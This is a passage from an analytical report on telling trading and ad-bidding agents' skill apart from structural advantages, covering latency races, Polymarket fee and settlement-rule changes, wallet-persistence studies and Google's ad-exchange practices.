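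Fast traders can also benefit others. In *Trading Fast and Slow*, Brogaard, Hagströmer and colleagues studied an optional speed upgrade at the Stockholm exchange and found that its buyers were mainly market makers, who used the extra speed to avoid trading at outdated prices. Trading conditions improved for both fast and slow traders. This is a good argument against treating all fast trading as harmful, but it doesn't settle whether speed is a skill, since a fee discount for market makers could also improve trading conditions.

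Speed pays only if rivals are slower, but this is a weaker reason to deny that speed is a skill than it seems, because forecasting also pays only when an agent does it better than the market. An agent with excellent forecasts that everyone shares would earn nothing from them. People who deny that speed is a skill also point out that firms can buy it.

The point about buying is stronger, but it applies to only part of a firm's speed. Suppose another firm's program took over the fastest firm's computers. It would inherit the microwave link and the space beside the exchange, which makes them structural advantages by the definition used here, but not the old program's efficient code. If the new program took 50 millionths of a second longer to decide, it would lose races that the old one won, and those losses would count against its skill. Baron and colleagues' measure includes both the time messages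 spend travelling and the time the program takes to decide, so it can't show how much of the fastest firm's lead came from the program.

Crediting the whole system means also counting the skill of the people who built the microwave link, but the link would work just as well for a worse program.

Even the part of a trading program's speed that comes from the program itself is weak evidence of its judgement in other work. To win a race, a program needs to detect that one price has moved and another has not. Winning thousands of races a day is no evidence that it could forecast a company's earnings, set a price for a new product or decide when to stop trading. This matters for language-model agents because their owners often want those abilities.

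### Removing the race

One way to find out how much of a trader's profit comes from being first is to change the rules so that being first stops mattering. Cramton and colleagues propose that exchanges replace continuous trading with frequent batch auctions, which would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then fill them together at a single price.

In the earlier example, the market maker on B would now have until the end of the interval to cancel the offer at £10.01. A rival that is 10 millionths of a second faster gains from its speed only if the price on A changes during the 10 millionths of a second when the rival can still react and the market maker cannot. The interval lasts 100,000 millionths of a second, so speed would decide about one case in 10,000. If the market maker fails to cancel, several traders will probably want the shares and have to outbid each other, which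 pushes the price towards £10.02 and gives most of the £2 back to the market maker.

Under these rules, a program that can predict where a price will be in an hour would lose almost nothing, while one that makes its money by winning races would lose nearly all its income. The difference between a program's profits under the two designs would therefore be a good estimate of what it earns by being first, as long as other traders didn't change their behaviour too much. But market makers would offer better prices once they were safe from races, and some of the fastest firms might leave.

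The Taiwan Stock Exchange made the opposite change in March 2020, switching from batches of about five seconds to continuous trading, according to The Trade, a trading-industry magazine. Citadel Securities' *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) compares Taiwan with Hong Kong over that period to account for the pandemic, which had raised trading volumes everywhere. It reports lower trading costs and more stable prices after the switch. Citadel Securities is a market maker with an interest in the answer. Academic researchers studying the same switch have instead found higher trading costs and more losses to better-informed traders.

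Both results provide little evidence about skill, because they concern the cost of trading across the market, and a test of skill would need the profits of individual firms before and after. Taiwan's batches were also about fifty times as long as those Cramton and colleagues suggest, so the switch changed more than the value of being a few millionths of a second faster.

In 2014, critics told Markets Media, a financial news site, that batch auctions would work properly only if every exchange adopted them and ran them at exactly the same times. According to one of the critics, Budish replied that an exchange is responsible only for removing races on its own market. That may be a fair answer about regulation, but in a trial on a single exchange, a firm could keep racing elsewhere, so its total profit would still include income from speed.

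### What counts as private information

Everyone in a latency race can see the information that starts it, but other traders profit from information their rivals don't have. An exclusive data feed is privileged access, like the tip about Jeff Bezos and the Super Bowl, but an agent that notices something others have missed in public documents is showing skill.

Some cases involve both skill and structural advantage. Baron and colleagues cite research by Adam Clark-Joseph, who found that high-frequency traders send small test orders and learn from how they are filled. The exchange notifies a trader of its own trades before they appear in the public feed, so the trader briefly knows something that others don't. Deciding to send the test order and interpreting the result take skill, but under the exchange's rules any trader who sent the same order would get the same early notice.

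### A model without information or market power

Economists can remove these advantages in theory, even when they can't in a live market. *The Limits of AI Trading* (Dou, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) models AI traders that have no private information and are each too small to influence prices. The size restriction matters because *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2023) had found that learning programs can keep their profits above competitive levels without any agreement or communication. Such profits come from weak competition rather than skill at reading the market.

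In the 2026 model, traders buy or sell an asset before they know its value v. A trader who buys x units at price p earns

π = (v − p)x − (γ/2)x²,

where γ sets how costly it is to hold a large position. Each human trader receives a private signal η, which is the true value plus some error. AI traders see only the price. They use Q-learning, a method that tries out different trading rules and keeps a running score of how well each one does. Some further traders buy and sell for unrelated reasons, which stops the price from revealing the value exactly.

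Dou and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the AI traders all end up buying

x = (E[v | p] − p)/γ,

where E[v | p] is the best estimate of the value that anyone could make from the price alone. They have nothing left to learn from prices. Even so, a fully rational human trader always earns more on average. The profit formula shows why, because the gap between them works out as

E[(E[v | η, p] − E[v | p])²] / (2γ).

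The term in parentheses is how much the private signal changes the best estimate of the asset's value. Both traders use the price perfectly, so the whole gap between them comes from the signal. As this report uses the terms, the human has a structural advantage but no more skill than the AI.

Dou and colleagues describe this as a limit on AI, saying that the most sophisticated humans "can always outperform AI". But the result depends on giving signals to the humans and none to the AI. If only the AI had the signals, the same mathematics would show that AI always wins. Language-model agents can read news and company reports, and their owners can buy data for them, so the theorem doesn't establish whether they can beat the best human traders.

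The more interesting comparison is with human traders who use their own signals correctly but learn nothing from the price. The AI has less information than these traders but uses it better, so any lead over them comes from skill. It can outperform them only when the private signals are moderately accurate and there is little unrelated trading to obscure the information in the price. The humans do better when their signals are very accurate, and when the signals are very inaccurate, the price contains too little information for the AI to learn from.

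Even this advantage shrinks as more people use it. All the AI traders learn the same rule, so they buy and sell together and move the price against themselves. Dou and colleagues prove that profit per AI trader falls towards zero as the number of AI traders grows. An agent's profits could therefore disappear only because many others had deployed one like it, even while it was still making the best possible use of prices.

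## Whether profits survive a change of fees or rules: evidence from prediction markets

If an exchange changes its fees or rules and an unchanged agent's profit disappears, the profit depended on the old terms. Outsiders can apply this test without seeing the agent's code or substituting another agent.

A fee can wipe out a skilled agent's profit, as it did for the Kalshi taker with a 1-cent edge, so profit before fees is a better test of skill. A new fee doesn't change that figure if the agent makes the same trades at the same prices. But a new settlement rule can reduce it to zero, and if it does, the agent had no edge apart from the old rule.

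Polymarket is a good place to run the test because a public blockchain records every trade and the wallets on both sides, a wallet being an address that holds money and trades. Researchers can follow a wallet before and after a change in fees or rules, which Kalshi's public data doesn't allow. However, one person can control several wallets, and the records don't show whether a wallet belongs to a person, a simple program or a language-model agent.

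### Difference-in-differences

Profits change for many reasons, so a drop after a new fee may have nothing to do with the fee. The usual remedy, called difference-in-differences, is to subtract the change in profits in a similar market without a new fee. The earlier suggestion for measuring Kalshi's parlay fee used this method.

Suppose an exchange starts charging takers in its 15-minute markets but not in its hourly ones, and the same agents trade in both. The table gives their average daily profits. (The numbers are invented.)

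| Market | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15-minute, new fee | $1,000 | $200 | −$800 |
| Hourly, no fee | $600 | $500 | −$100 |
| Difference | | | −$700 |

Profits fell by $800 where the fee applied, but they also fell by $100 where it didn't, perhaps because it was a quiet month for bitcoin. Subtracting that $100 leaves $700 as the effect of the fee. The calculation assumes that profits in both markets would have changed by the same amount without the fee. Researchers usually check whether the two moved together in earlier months. If they did, the assumption is more plausible, but not proven.

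A harder problem is that agents or their builders adapt. Some will start posting orders instead of accepting them, to avoid the fee. If this brought profits in the 15-minute markets back up to $700, the estimated effect would be only −$200, even though $700 of the original programs' daily profit depended on free trading. Others may move to the hourly markets and compete away the profits there. If this lowered hourly profits to $100, the estimate would be −$300.

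An owner who wants to know what the business will earn after the next fee change should include adaptation, but someone who wants to know why last year's program made money has to hold the program fixed.

### Polymarket's fee on 15-minute markets

Polymarket's 15-minute crypto contracts pay $1 if a coin's price moves in the stated direction over a 15-minute window. Polymarket charged no fee to trade them until January 2026. *Polymarket Introduces Dynamic Fees to Curb Latency Arbitrage in Short-Term Crypto Markets* (Chepkova, 2026) describes how bots took advantage of this. Polymarket's odds lagged slightly behind coin prices on the large crypto exchanges. When a coin moved, a bot could buy the side that had become more likely while its price was still near 50 cents, then sell moments later when the odds caught up. At least one wallet made thousands of such trades in a month and almost always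 won. This is a latency race like those in London, and anyone looking only at the wallet's record could easily mistake its speed for excellent forecasting.

In January, Polymarket introduced a taker fee that is highest relative to trade size at the price where the bots were most active. Polymarket's *Maker Rebates Program* lists the fee amounts.

| Price (cents) | Fee per 100 shares | Fee as share of trade |
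|---|---|---|
| 10 | $0.02 | 0.20% |
| 25 | $0.22 | 0.88% |
| 50 | $0.78 | 1.56% |
| 75 | $0.66 | 0.88% |
| 90 | $0.18 | 0.20% |

These figures fit the formula 0.25 × p³ × (1 − p)² dollars per share, where p is the price in dollars. A bot that buys at about 50 cents by accepting an offer and later sells by accepting a bid pays the fee twice, so the price has to rise by about 1.6 cents before the bot makes a profit. A bot that gains half a cent a share by lagging slightly less behind the crypto exchanges than its rivals do would go from steady profits to steady losses.

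Chepkova gives a peak fee rate of 3.15%, about twice the figure in Polymarket's table, and says the fee exceeds the usual margin on these trades, making the strategy "unprofitable at scale". The article appeared as the fee began, so the claim about profitability was a prediction.

The evidence from after the fee change covers volume, not profit. *Faster, Shorter, More Automated* (Armani, 2026) classified wallets as bots if they traded very often and on many days. Between 15 February and 15 March, bots accounted for 62% of volume in the 15-minute markets and 55% in the new five-minute ones. Armani counted only takers, so these bots were trading despite the fee. In the five-minute markets, 6,189 bot wallets made 56 million trades, while 43,898 casual wallets made 166,000.

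Some automated strategies probably survived, since it seems unlikely that so many bots would keep trading at a loss. But Armani has no matching figures from before the fee, and the bots trading in March may not be the ones that traded in December. The launch of the five-minute markets also complicates any comparison. Volume in the 15-minute markets had dropped by 45%, from $260 million to $143 million, within a week of the five-minute markets' first full week of trading. To isolate the fee's effect, an analyst would do best to stop before the launch on 12 February, which leaves about five weeks of data.

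### What the staggered fee dates show

Polymarket extended the fee in stages, so markets with the fee can also be compared with markets that did not yet have it. Qin and Yang (2026), in *Polymarket-v1 Database*, published 1.2 billion trade records from the exchange's first version, which ran from November 2022 to April 2026. They report that the fee began in January for crypto, February for selected sports and March for politics and most other subjects. In February, for example, politics markets did not yet have the fee and can serve as the comparison for the sports markets that did.

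Qin and Yang estimate

Y = β × Fee + market average + month average + ε,

where Y is some measure of a market in a given month and Fee is 1 if the fee applied and 0 if it didn't. The market average removes lasting differences between markets, and the month average removes changes that affected all of them. What remains in β is the difference-in-differences estimate.

In the main sample, the fee was associated with a 0.8-cent increase in the estimated spread, the cost of trading immediately instead of waiting. Each order also moved prices more, and VPIN, a measure of how one-sided trading is, rose by 0.016. Qin and Yang take this as a sign that casual traders left while better-informed ones stayed, and that makers widened spreads to protect themselves. The estimated share of wash trading, in which traders trade with themselves to inflate volume, fell by 0.036 percentage points.

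Qin and Yang warn against taking most of these numbers literally. VPIN was already trending before the fees. Some of the t-statistics exceed 100, which they call implausible and attribute to standard errors that are too small. Their method can also give wrong estimates when the fee's effect varies between markets or over time. For instance, when politics markets began charging in March, the method compared them partly with crypto markets that had charged since January and may still have been adjusting. They consider the wash-trading result more reliable because that measure was stable before the fees began.

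The estimate that spreads rose by 0.8 cents wherever the fee applied is also hard to reconcile with the paper's yearly figures. The median spread was 0.67 cents in 2025 and 0.78 cents in 2026. An increase of 0.8 cents should have raised the median by more than 0.11 cents, unless the fee applied to few of the markets.

The main sample has a more basic limitation for judging agents, because it leaves out "Up or Down" markets, including the 15-minute crypto contracts where the fee began and bots dominate. In mid-January Polymarket was still telling users that all its other markets were free. If Qin and Yang counted the remaining crypto markets as charging fees from January, they misclassified some that were still free. Separate estimates for the Up or Down markets show a much larger increase in VPIN, of 0.095, which would fit casual traders leaving and bots staying. None of these measures tracks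 individual traders' profits, so the study can't show whose profits survived.

### Profits that depended on a settlement rule

Polymarket's change to its settlement rule in August 2026 comes closer to a full test, because researchers followed the same wallets before and after it. The rule applied to a contract on whether bitcoin would rise over five minutes, which at first settled on the price at a single instant. In *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Dai, Jia and Yu (2026) argue that some holders of the contract traded bitcoin itself just before that instant to push its price to the side they had bet on.

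Dai and colleagues used only data from the crypto exchange Binance to identify suspect five-minute periods, those with unusually heavy bitcoin trading at the very end. They then looked for wallets that had traded in at least five of these periods and gained at least $2,000 in them, and found 821 out of about 243,000. Between 12 February and 8 April, these wallets made $8.2 million in the suspect periods and roughly broke even in all the others. Ordinary traders lost $7.6 million in the suspect periods.

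These wallets qualified on their gains, not on any observation of what their owners were doing. Some owners may have been lucky or had other information. Breaking even in the other periods is also weaker evidence than it looks, because lucky wallets picked for gains in one set of periods would look ordinary in the rest.

On 7 August Polymarket began settling the contract on an average price, and from 14 August the average covered the last 60 seconds. Trading in the last ten seconds could now move the settlement price by only a sixth as much. Dai and colleagues found 921 wallets that met the same criteria in the 79 days before the change, and followed them for 79 days under the 60-second rule.

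| The 921 wallets | 20 May to 6 August | 14 August to 31 October |
|---|---|---|
| Wallets still trading | 921 | 323 |
| Share of the contract's volume | 11% | 7% |
| Profit in suspect periods | $7.4 million | $8,000 |
| Profit in other periods | −$1.1 million | $0.4 million |

These profits are before fees, so fees can't explain the collapse. Selection can explain some of it, because any group chosen for high profits will tend to do worse later, even under the same rules. Following the 821 wallets from spring into early summer, before the rule changed, would show how large that effect is.

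The better evidence comes from the contracts' outcomes, which don't depend on how anyone chose the wallets. Before the change, a side with at least a 90% chance of winning, according to market prices, lost 27% of the time when heavy late trading went against it, compared with 0.7% in normal periods. After the change, the figures were 2.5% and 2.0%. Late trading decided some outcomes before the change and almost none after it.

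Dai and colleagues also checked whether traders adapted by spreading their bitcoin trades over the whole minute, and found little sign of it. The 323 wallets that stayed made $0.4 million before fees in the other periods, which could be a loss after fees. The earlier loss of $1.1 million covers all 921 wallets, so comparing the two figures doesn't show whether these 323 had changed how they traded.

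The change was an imperfect natural experiment. Polymarket made it after Bloomberg reported the first version of the study in July, so some traders may have stopped because of the publicity.

Dai and colleagues used difference-in-differences to test whether the 15-minute contract had the same problem. It settled at every third five-minute mark, so they compared those marks with the others, before and after its launch. The 15-minute contract raised late bitcoin trading by about 7%, compared with 50% for the five-minute contract. An agent's profits on one contract may therefore depend on a rule that hardly matters on another, even when both are bets on nearly the same question.

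### Rebates, rewards and other terms

A subsidy changes what an agent's owner earns without changing the agent's trades. Polymarket passes some of its fee revenue to makers in proportion to how many of their orders other traders accept. It paid out all of the fees for the first three days, then only 20%. Within two weeks, a maker's average rebate on a share priced at 50 cents would have risen from nothing to about 0.78 cents and then fallen to about 0.16 cents, with no change in the maker's trading program.

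According to Armani, Polymarket collected $23.7 million in fees between 7 January and 30 March and returned 20% to 25% of that, or roughly $5 million to $6 million, to makers. Most of the returned money probably went to a few traders, because the largest 1% of maker wallets in Qin and Yang's data handled 84% of makers' volume over the exchange's lifetime.

In its *Liquidity Provider Program*, Kalshi auctions some of its subsidies by asking market makers for the smallest reward they would accept for meeting set requirements in a particular group of markets. A high bid suggests that the firm expects to need the subsidy. A firm that expects to profit from quoting prices anyway, perhaps because of skill, lower costs or better data, could ask for very little. In mid-2026 six of the nine programmes had a single provider and three had two, so competition may not have pushed the rewards down very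 far.

Rewards can also make an agent look worse than it is. Kalshi's *Combo Incentive Program* can pay only for maker orders on the side that other makers avoid. An agent that takes that side to earn the payment may be making a sensible decision even if it loses money on the trades. An evaluator who excluded the payment but counted the trades would blame the agent for losses it accepted in order to earn the payment.

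Some terms of a trading firm's deal with an exchange never appear in its trading account. O'Boyle's February article cites a Bloomberg report that Jump Trading, a high-frequency firm, would take stakes in both Kalshi and Polymarket in return for making markets on them. Breen's *Equity for Liquidity* describes the stakes as small, but a small stake in a fast-growing exchange could be worth more than the trading profits. Jump's programs could then be worth running even if they lost money on every contract.

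Collateral rules also affect returns. Tupikova (2026), in *Kalshi Asks the CFTC to Let Institutions Trade Event Contracts on Margin*, reports that Kalshi's clearing house has asked its regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, to let a few large traders put up less than the full value of some contracts. With the same forecast, a trader who gains 1 cent on a 50-cent contract earns 2% after putting up full collateral and 4% after putting up half.

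Kalshi's affiliate, Kalshi Trading, also makes markets on the exchange. Critics say this gives Kalshi a stake in its customers' losses. *The House Always Wins, Even on House-less Kalshi* (Davis-Diver, 2026) quotes Kalshi's contrary claim from its FAQ page: "With Kalshi, there is no house. We don't win when our customers lose." That is roughly true of the exchange, which collects fees whoever wins, but not of the affiliate, which gains when the customer on the other side of its trade loses. The affiliate's accounts would also be a poor guide to its skill, because any fees it pays go to a related company.

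Outside market makers must quote on both sides to get the reduced fees and adjusted position limits mentioned earlier. In a filing with the regulator, Kalshi also sets minimum sizes and a maximum spread for these quotes. It excludes trades within a single firm from any reward, which matters because rewards for trading can tempt a firm to trade with itself. In September, rumours spread of wash trading in Kalshi's perpetual futures, a separate product. Kalshi (2026) called the rumours false and explained its incentives.

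The Roosevelt Institute's *Since Kalshi's Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* (2026) found that professional traders capture most of the profits on prediction markets. Either better forecasting or better terms alone could produce this result. To separate the two explanations, an analyst would need to know each firm's fees, rewards and collateral, which are mostly set out in private agreements.

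### The cost of running the model

Published results for trading agents usually deduct trading fees but not the cost of the model, so the reported profits are in effect subsidized by whoever pays for the model.

The price of running a model matters little when the stakes are large, but it can erase a small profit. Alpha Arena's software prompted each model for a decision every two or three minutes for 16 days, or about 9,000 times. Qwen3 Max gained about $2,200, or about 24 cents per decision, and DeepSeek gained $489, or about 5 cents. If each decision had cost 6 cents to generate, Qwen3 Max would have kept most of its profit, but DeepSeek would have lost money.

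When stakes are small, running the model can cost more than the agent earns. Jia and Sun (2027), in *Beyond Profit Rankings*, built a system that copies successful Polymarket wallets, while a group of language-model agents investigates why those wallets made their trades. In a simulation from 13 to 24 October 2026, the copying made $44.18 after trading fees. The agents ran on two Nvidia RTX 5090 graphics cards, which launched at $1,999 each. Spread over three years, that price comes to about $3.65 a day for both cards, or $44 for the 12 days. This is about as much as the copying made, and it excludes electricity and the rest of the computer.

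This accounting is harsh, because simple rules decided which trades to copy, while the agents wrote explanations. Someone who wanted only the copying could switch the agents off. The cards would also cost the same if the system traded a hundred times as much, although larger orders would get worse prices. An agent's profit after computing costs therefore depends as much on the size of its account as on its decisions.

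### Whether successful wallets stay successful

If profits came only from luck, last month's winners would do no better than anyone else this month. Jia and Sun looked at about 1.5 million Polymarket wallets that traded in 2026. About 69% had lost money, and the top 1% had made 89% of all the gains. They then chose 1,101 wallets with good records and tracked their weekly profits. The selection criteria included winning at least 65% of bets over 180 days.

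A wallet that made money one week had 2.63 times the odds of making money the next week, compared with a wallet that didn't. For example, if wallets with no profit one week had a 40% chance of profit the next, wallets with a profit would have a 64% chance. But in many of the unprofitable weeks, the wallet neither gained nor lost money. Such a wallet was probably idle, and an idle wallet is unlikely to make a profit the next week either.

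Without those cases, most of the pattern disappeared. Jia and Sun measured their forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome. Knowing whether a wallet had profited the week before improved the score by less than 1%, from 0.2480 to 0.2459. So the wallets' success persisted a little from week to week, but not enough to help much in choosing whom to follow.

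The same study also shows that a test can easily mistake luck for skill if it treats related bets as independent. Ten bets on related events provide much less evidence of skill than ten unrelated bets. In simulations that ignored these links, between 12.5% and 39.4% of the wallets that seemed skilled were not. Accounting for the links reduced that share to about half a percent.

Copying the wallets did not work well either. In the simulation, one bet on the cryptocurrency ether made $56, while the other trades together lost $12. Jia and Sun also made 20 real purchases of about $1 each and lost $3.04. Their orders typically went through nearly two minutes after the original trade and cost an average of 0.6 cents more per share. That price difference probably accounts for well under a dollar of the loss, and the rest is within the range of ordinary luck for 20 small bets. The trial shows that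 copying is technically possible, but it is far too small to show whether copying is profitable or whether the original traders had skill that a late follower can't capture.

### Skill in timing

The best evidence of lasting skill comes from Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Whether Is Not When*. Polymarket often lists the same question with several deadlines, such as whether the United States would strike Iran by 28 February, by 31 March or by 31 December. A trader can profit by knowing whether the event will happen or by knowing when. Fan and colleagues separate the two with the formula

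q(y − p) = qG(Y − π) + qY(y − G).

Here q is the number of shares bought, p is the price per share, and y is 1 if the event happens by that contract's deadline and 0 if it doesn't. π and Y are the price and outcome of the contract with the latest deadline. G is p/π, the chance that the event happens by the earlier deadline if it happens at all.

On 21 February 2026 the contract for 28 February cost 20 cents and the one for 31 December cost 75 cents, so G was about 0.27. The strike came on 28 February, so someone who had bought one share of the earlier contract made 80 cents. By the formula, about 7 cents of that came from being right that a strike would happen (0.27 × 0.25), and 73 cents came from being right about the date (1 − 0.27).

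Fan and colleagues applied this to 9.3 million trades on geopolitical questions. To test for luck, they reversed all of an account's bets on randomly chosen questions, repeated this 2,000 times, and compared the account's actual profit with the results. Among 13,241 accounts with timing profits or losses on at least five questions, 7.8% did significantly better than chance at the 5% level. After correcting for luck, they estimate that 1.4% to 3.8% of these accounts, or roughly 190 to 500, had skill in timing. The estimate is 7.0% to 10.7% among accounts that traded on at least ten questions. The estimated share with skill in predicting whether events would happen is zero in the larger group and under 2% in the more active one.

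The timing profits also lasted. Of the accounts that did significantly well on the earlier half of the questions, 22.5% did so on the later half, compared with 9.0% of other accounts. Luck would not produce this gap, so these accounts had some lasting advantage.

However, that advantage may not come from knowing when events will happen. When Fan and colleagues tried to predict whether an event would happen within three days, adding the skilled accounts' recent trades made the forecasts slightly worse than using prices alone. The skilled accounts were also makers, the side that posts the order, in 62% of their volume, compared with 36% for other accounts.

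Income from making markets could explain both facts, because the formula counts it as timing profit. Suppose the fair price of the 28 February contract is 20 cents and a maker buys it for 19 from an impatient seller. The maker expects to gain 1 cent without any opinion about Iran. The lower price reduces G, and if the December contract is fairly priced, the whole cent counts as timing profit. The test for luck doesn't remove it, since reversing the trade would mean selling at 19 cents, for an average loss of 1 cent.

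Profitable market making takes skill, but a different skill from forecasting wars, and it depends much more on fees, rebates and speed. Polymarket records who posted each order, so researchers could repeat the test using only the trades in which an account accepted someone else's price. This would exclude makers' income from the spread, and any remaining timing skill would be much harder to attribute to the account's position.

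## Whether winning ad auctions shows better bidding: the case of Google's exchange

Polymarket's traders compete on an exchange that someone else runs, but Google runs a large online ad exchange, makes much of the software that bids on it, and supplies most publishers with the software that picks the winning ad. A bid may win through Google's exchange because the bidder judged the value of showing the ad well, or because Google's other software gave the bid an advantage.

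US judge Leonie Brinkema examined this arrangement in detail in *United States of America, et al. v. Google LLC* (reproduced by FindLaw) and ruled in April 2025 that Google had illegally monopolised two advertising markets. The bidders in the case are automated systems that estimate what an ad is worth and bid in a fraction of a second. They are not language-model agents, but such an agent would face the same rules and fees if it bought ads on these exchanges.

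### How one ad is sold

When someone opens a web page with space for an ad, the publisher's ad server requests offers from ad exchanges. Google has both an ad server, DFP, and an exchange, AdX. Each exchange sends a description of the space and the reader to advertisers' buying tools, which reply with bids. Google makes two of these tools, Google Ads (formerly AdWords) and DV360, which is for larger advertisers. The exchange takes its highest bid, subtracts its take rate (the percentage it keeps) and offers the rest to the publisher. The ad server chooses among the offers, and the winning ad loads with the page.

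A buying tool's main task is to estimate what showing the ad is worth. Suppose a click is worth 60 cents to the advertiser and the tool estimates the chance of a click at 0.2%. Showing the ad is then worth $1.20 per thousand showings, the industry's usual pricing unit. A tool that wrongly estimated the chance at 0.3% would bid up to $1.80 and win more auctions, but it would lose money on many of them. A high win rate is therefore weak evidence of good bidding, even under fair rules.

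After the buying tool has bid, the exchange's fee and the ad server's method of comparing offers also affect who wins. Google controlled both for any bid that went through AdX to a publisher using DFP.

### First Look

Under a policy called First Look, DFP offered each space to AdX before seeing live bids from other exchanges. AdX had to beat a minimum price, usually based on the average that rival exchanges had paid in the past. In one example, AdX won with a bid of $1.07 even though two rivals would have bid $1.10 and $1.08. An evaluator who looked only at wins would have ranked the rivals lower, even though they valued the space more highly.

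Using past averages also affected which ad spaces rivals could win. In a hypothetical example, a rival exchange would pay $1.60 for half of a publisher's spaces and $0.50 for the other half, an average of $1.05. If buyers on AdX agree about which spaces are valuable, AdX can take all the good ones for slightly more than $1.05, leaving the rival with the poor ones. The rival's average then falls towards $0.50, which lowers the price AdX has to beat next time. The rival's bidders would seem to be bad at choosing ad spaces, even though their estimates were right.

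### Last Look

Publishers found a way to collect live bids from several exchanges before DFP made its choice. DFP then passed the best of these bids to AdX as the price to beat. Simpson Thacher's *District Court Rules Google Is a Monopolist in Ad Tech* (2025) quotes the court as saying that this policy, called Last Look, gave AdX a "unique opportunity" to adjust its bids in response to the best rival bid. PPC Land (2026), an advertising news site, reports that Index Exchange, a rival suing Google, compares the policy to opening the envelope with the winning bid and then bidding last.

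Suppose, ignoring the exchange's fee, that a space is worth $1.20 to an advertiser and the best rival bid is $0.90. In a sealed auction where the winner pays its own bid, the advertiser's tool has to guess what others will offer. If it bids $1.00, it wins but pays 10 cents more than the rival bid. If it bids $0.85, it loses a space it should have bought. With Last Look, it can bid $0.91. Predicting rivals' bids is one of the harder parts of bidding, and Last Look made that skill unnecessary for anyone buying through AdX.

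It also exposed rival bidders to adverse selection, because they won only when no buyer on AdX would pay slightly more for the space. If some AdX buyers knew that a particular reader rarely clicked on ads, they would leave that reader to the rivals. Kalshi's makers face the same problem when better-informed traders accept their orders. A rival bidder could estimate the value of ad space accurately on average and still overpay for the space it won.

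### Variable take rates

AdX normally kept 20% of a winning bid. Judge Brinkema found that Google ran a programme, Sell-Side Dynamic Revenue Share, that varied this rate from ad to ad. AdX took closer to 15% when an ad was contested and about 25% on other ads.

A bid of b at a take rate of t gives the publisher b × (1 − t). If a rival exchange offers the publisher r after its own fee, the AdX bid wins when

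b × (1 − t) > r, or b > r ÷ (1 − t).

Suppose the rival offers $0.86 and an advertiser bids $1.05 through AdX.

| AdX take rate | Publisher receives from the $1.05 bid | Result | Lowest bid that matches the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $0.79 | Loses | $1.15 |
| 20% | $0.84 | Loses | $1.08 |
| 15% | $0.89 | Wins | $1.01 |

The bid loses at the normal fee and wins at the lower one, although the bidder's judgement hasn't changed. A bidder on an exchange with a fixed 20% fee would have to offer about $1.08 to win the same ad slot. If this advertiser's win rate rose after Google introduced the programme, the rise would not be evidence that the bidding software had improved.

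On this ad, the publisher gains 3 cents from Google's fee cut. Discounts like this are normal in competitive markets and can be hard to object to individually. But AdX recovered the money by keeping more from ads where it faced less competition. If it kept 15% of half the ad spending and 25% of the other half, it would still keep 20% overall. To use discounts efficiently, AdX also had to know when one would change the outcome, and Last Look gave it the price to beat.

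A publisher could offset some of these advantages by setting a higher minimum price for AdX than for other exchanges. Google removed that option in 2019 with its Unified Pricing Rules, a change it presented as a simplification. The court condemned these rules, along with First Look, Last Look and the variable take rates.

### Lower bids on rival exchanges

Project Poirot changed the bids themselves, whereas First Look, Last Look and the variable take rates helped AdX after a bidder had named its price. Starting in 2017, Poirot cut DV360's bids on rival exchanges by as much as 90% but left its AdX bids at full value. Index Exchange alleges the same in its own lawsuit. An advertiser using DV360 would therefore have won less often on rival exchanges, and those exchanges would have seemed to attract weaker demand.

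A bidding tool can have an innocent reason to bid less on some exchanges. AdX then ran second-price auctions, in which the winner pays the second-highest bid, so it made sense to bid the full value of the ad space to the advertiser. Other exchanges had begun to charge winners their own bids. Bidding the full value there would leave the advertiser with no gain from winning, so a good tool would bid less.

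How far a bidder should bid below an ad space's value depends on the competition. Suppose a space is worth $2.00 and the best rival bid is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $2.00. A bid of $1.00 wins half the time and gains $1.00 with each win, an average of 50 cents per auction. No other bid has a higher average gain, so a 50% cut is good bidding. A 90% cut, to $0.20, wins a tenth of the time and gains an average of 18 cents. Such a large cut would make sense only if rival bids were usually very low. To tell skilled bidding from favouritism, an analyst would need to check whether Poirot's cuts raised advertisers' gains on each exchange, or were larger than that goal justified and moved business to AdX.

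Google Ads raises a simpler problem, because most of its bids never reached rival exchanges. Teads, an advertising company that sued Google in August 2026, alleges that about 90% of Google Ads demand goes only through AdX and that Google Ads accounts for around 30% of impressions (single showings of an ad) sold through automated systems. If both figures are right and apply to the same market, about 27% of those impressions go to advertisers that no other exchange could have served. AdX would win these sales even if its auctions were badly designed.

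### Project Bernanke

Texas, which leads a group of states in a separate lawsuit, also alleges that Google's Project Bernanke used records of past bids on AdX to adjust the bids of advertisers who bought through Google's own tools, making them more likely to win. In an internal document, Google projected that Bernanke would bring in $230 million in 2013. Google replied that other buying tools have comparable data.

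The projection is an estimate of what the programme would earn. It doesn't settle the dispute, because some of those earnings could have come from a better bidding method, some from the data and some from the large number of advertisers using Google's tools.

Google's reply, if it is right, matters because judging the bidder's skill requires knowing which records Bernanke used. Every buying tool can record its own bids and learn which ones won. If Bernanke used only those records, a competent rival with as many customers could have done the same, and Google's gains would reflect its method and its scale. An exchange also receives the bids of everyone else who uses it. If Bernanke used those, Google's tools had access that no outside tool could match, however well designed.

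### How access can turn into skill

Judge Brinkema also found that First Look gave Google data for training its bidding models. This makes skill harder to separate from structural advantage, because a past advantage can improve a bidder's current skill.

A bidder that wins an ad finds out whether the reader clicked. A bidder that loses doesn't, so a policy that helps one side win also helps it learn. If the true chance of a click is q and the bidder has seen the results of n similar ads, the typical error in its estimate, as a share of q, is

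√((1 − q) ÷ (q × n)).

For the advertiser with a 0.2% chance of a click and ads worth $1.20 per thousand, this gives the following errors.

| Similar ads already shown | Typical error in the estimate | Effect on a $1.20 bid |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 22% | $0.27 |
| 100,000 | 7% | $0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 2% | $0.03 |

An error of 27 cents is far larger than the few cents that separated the bids in the First Look example. A bidder with a hundred times as much data has a tenth of the error, so it can avoid many bad purchases that its rival will make. The benefit shrinks as data accumulates and matters most for unusual ads and small websites. Real bidding models also learn from similar ads, so they need less data than this simple formula implies.

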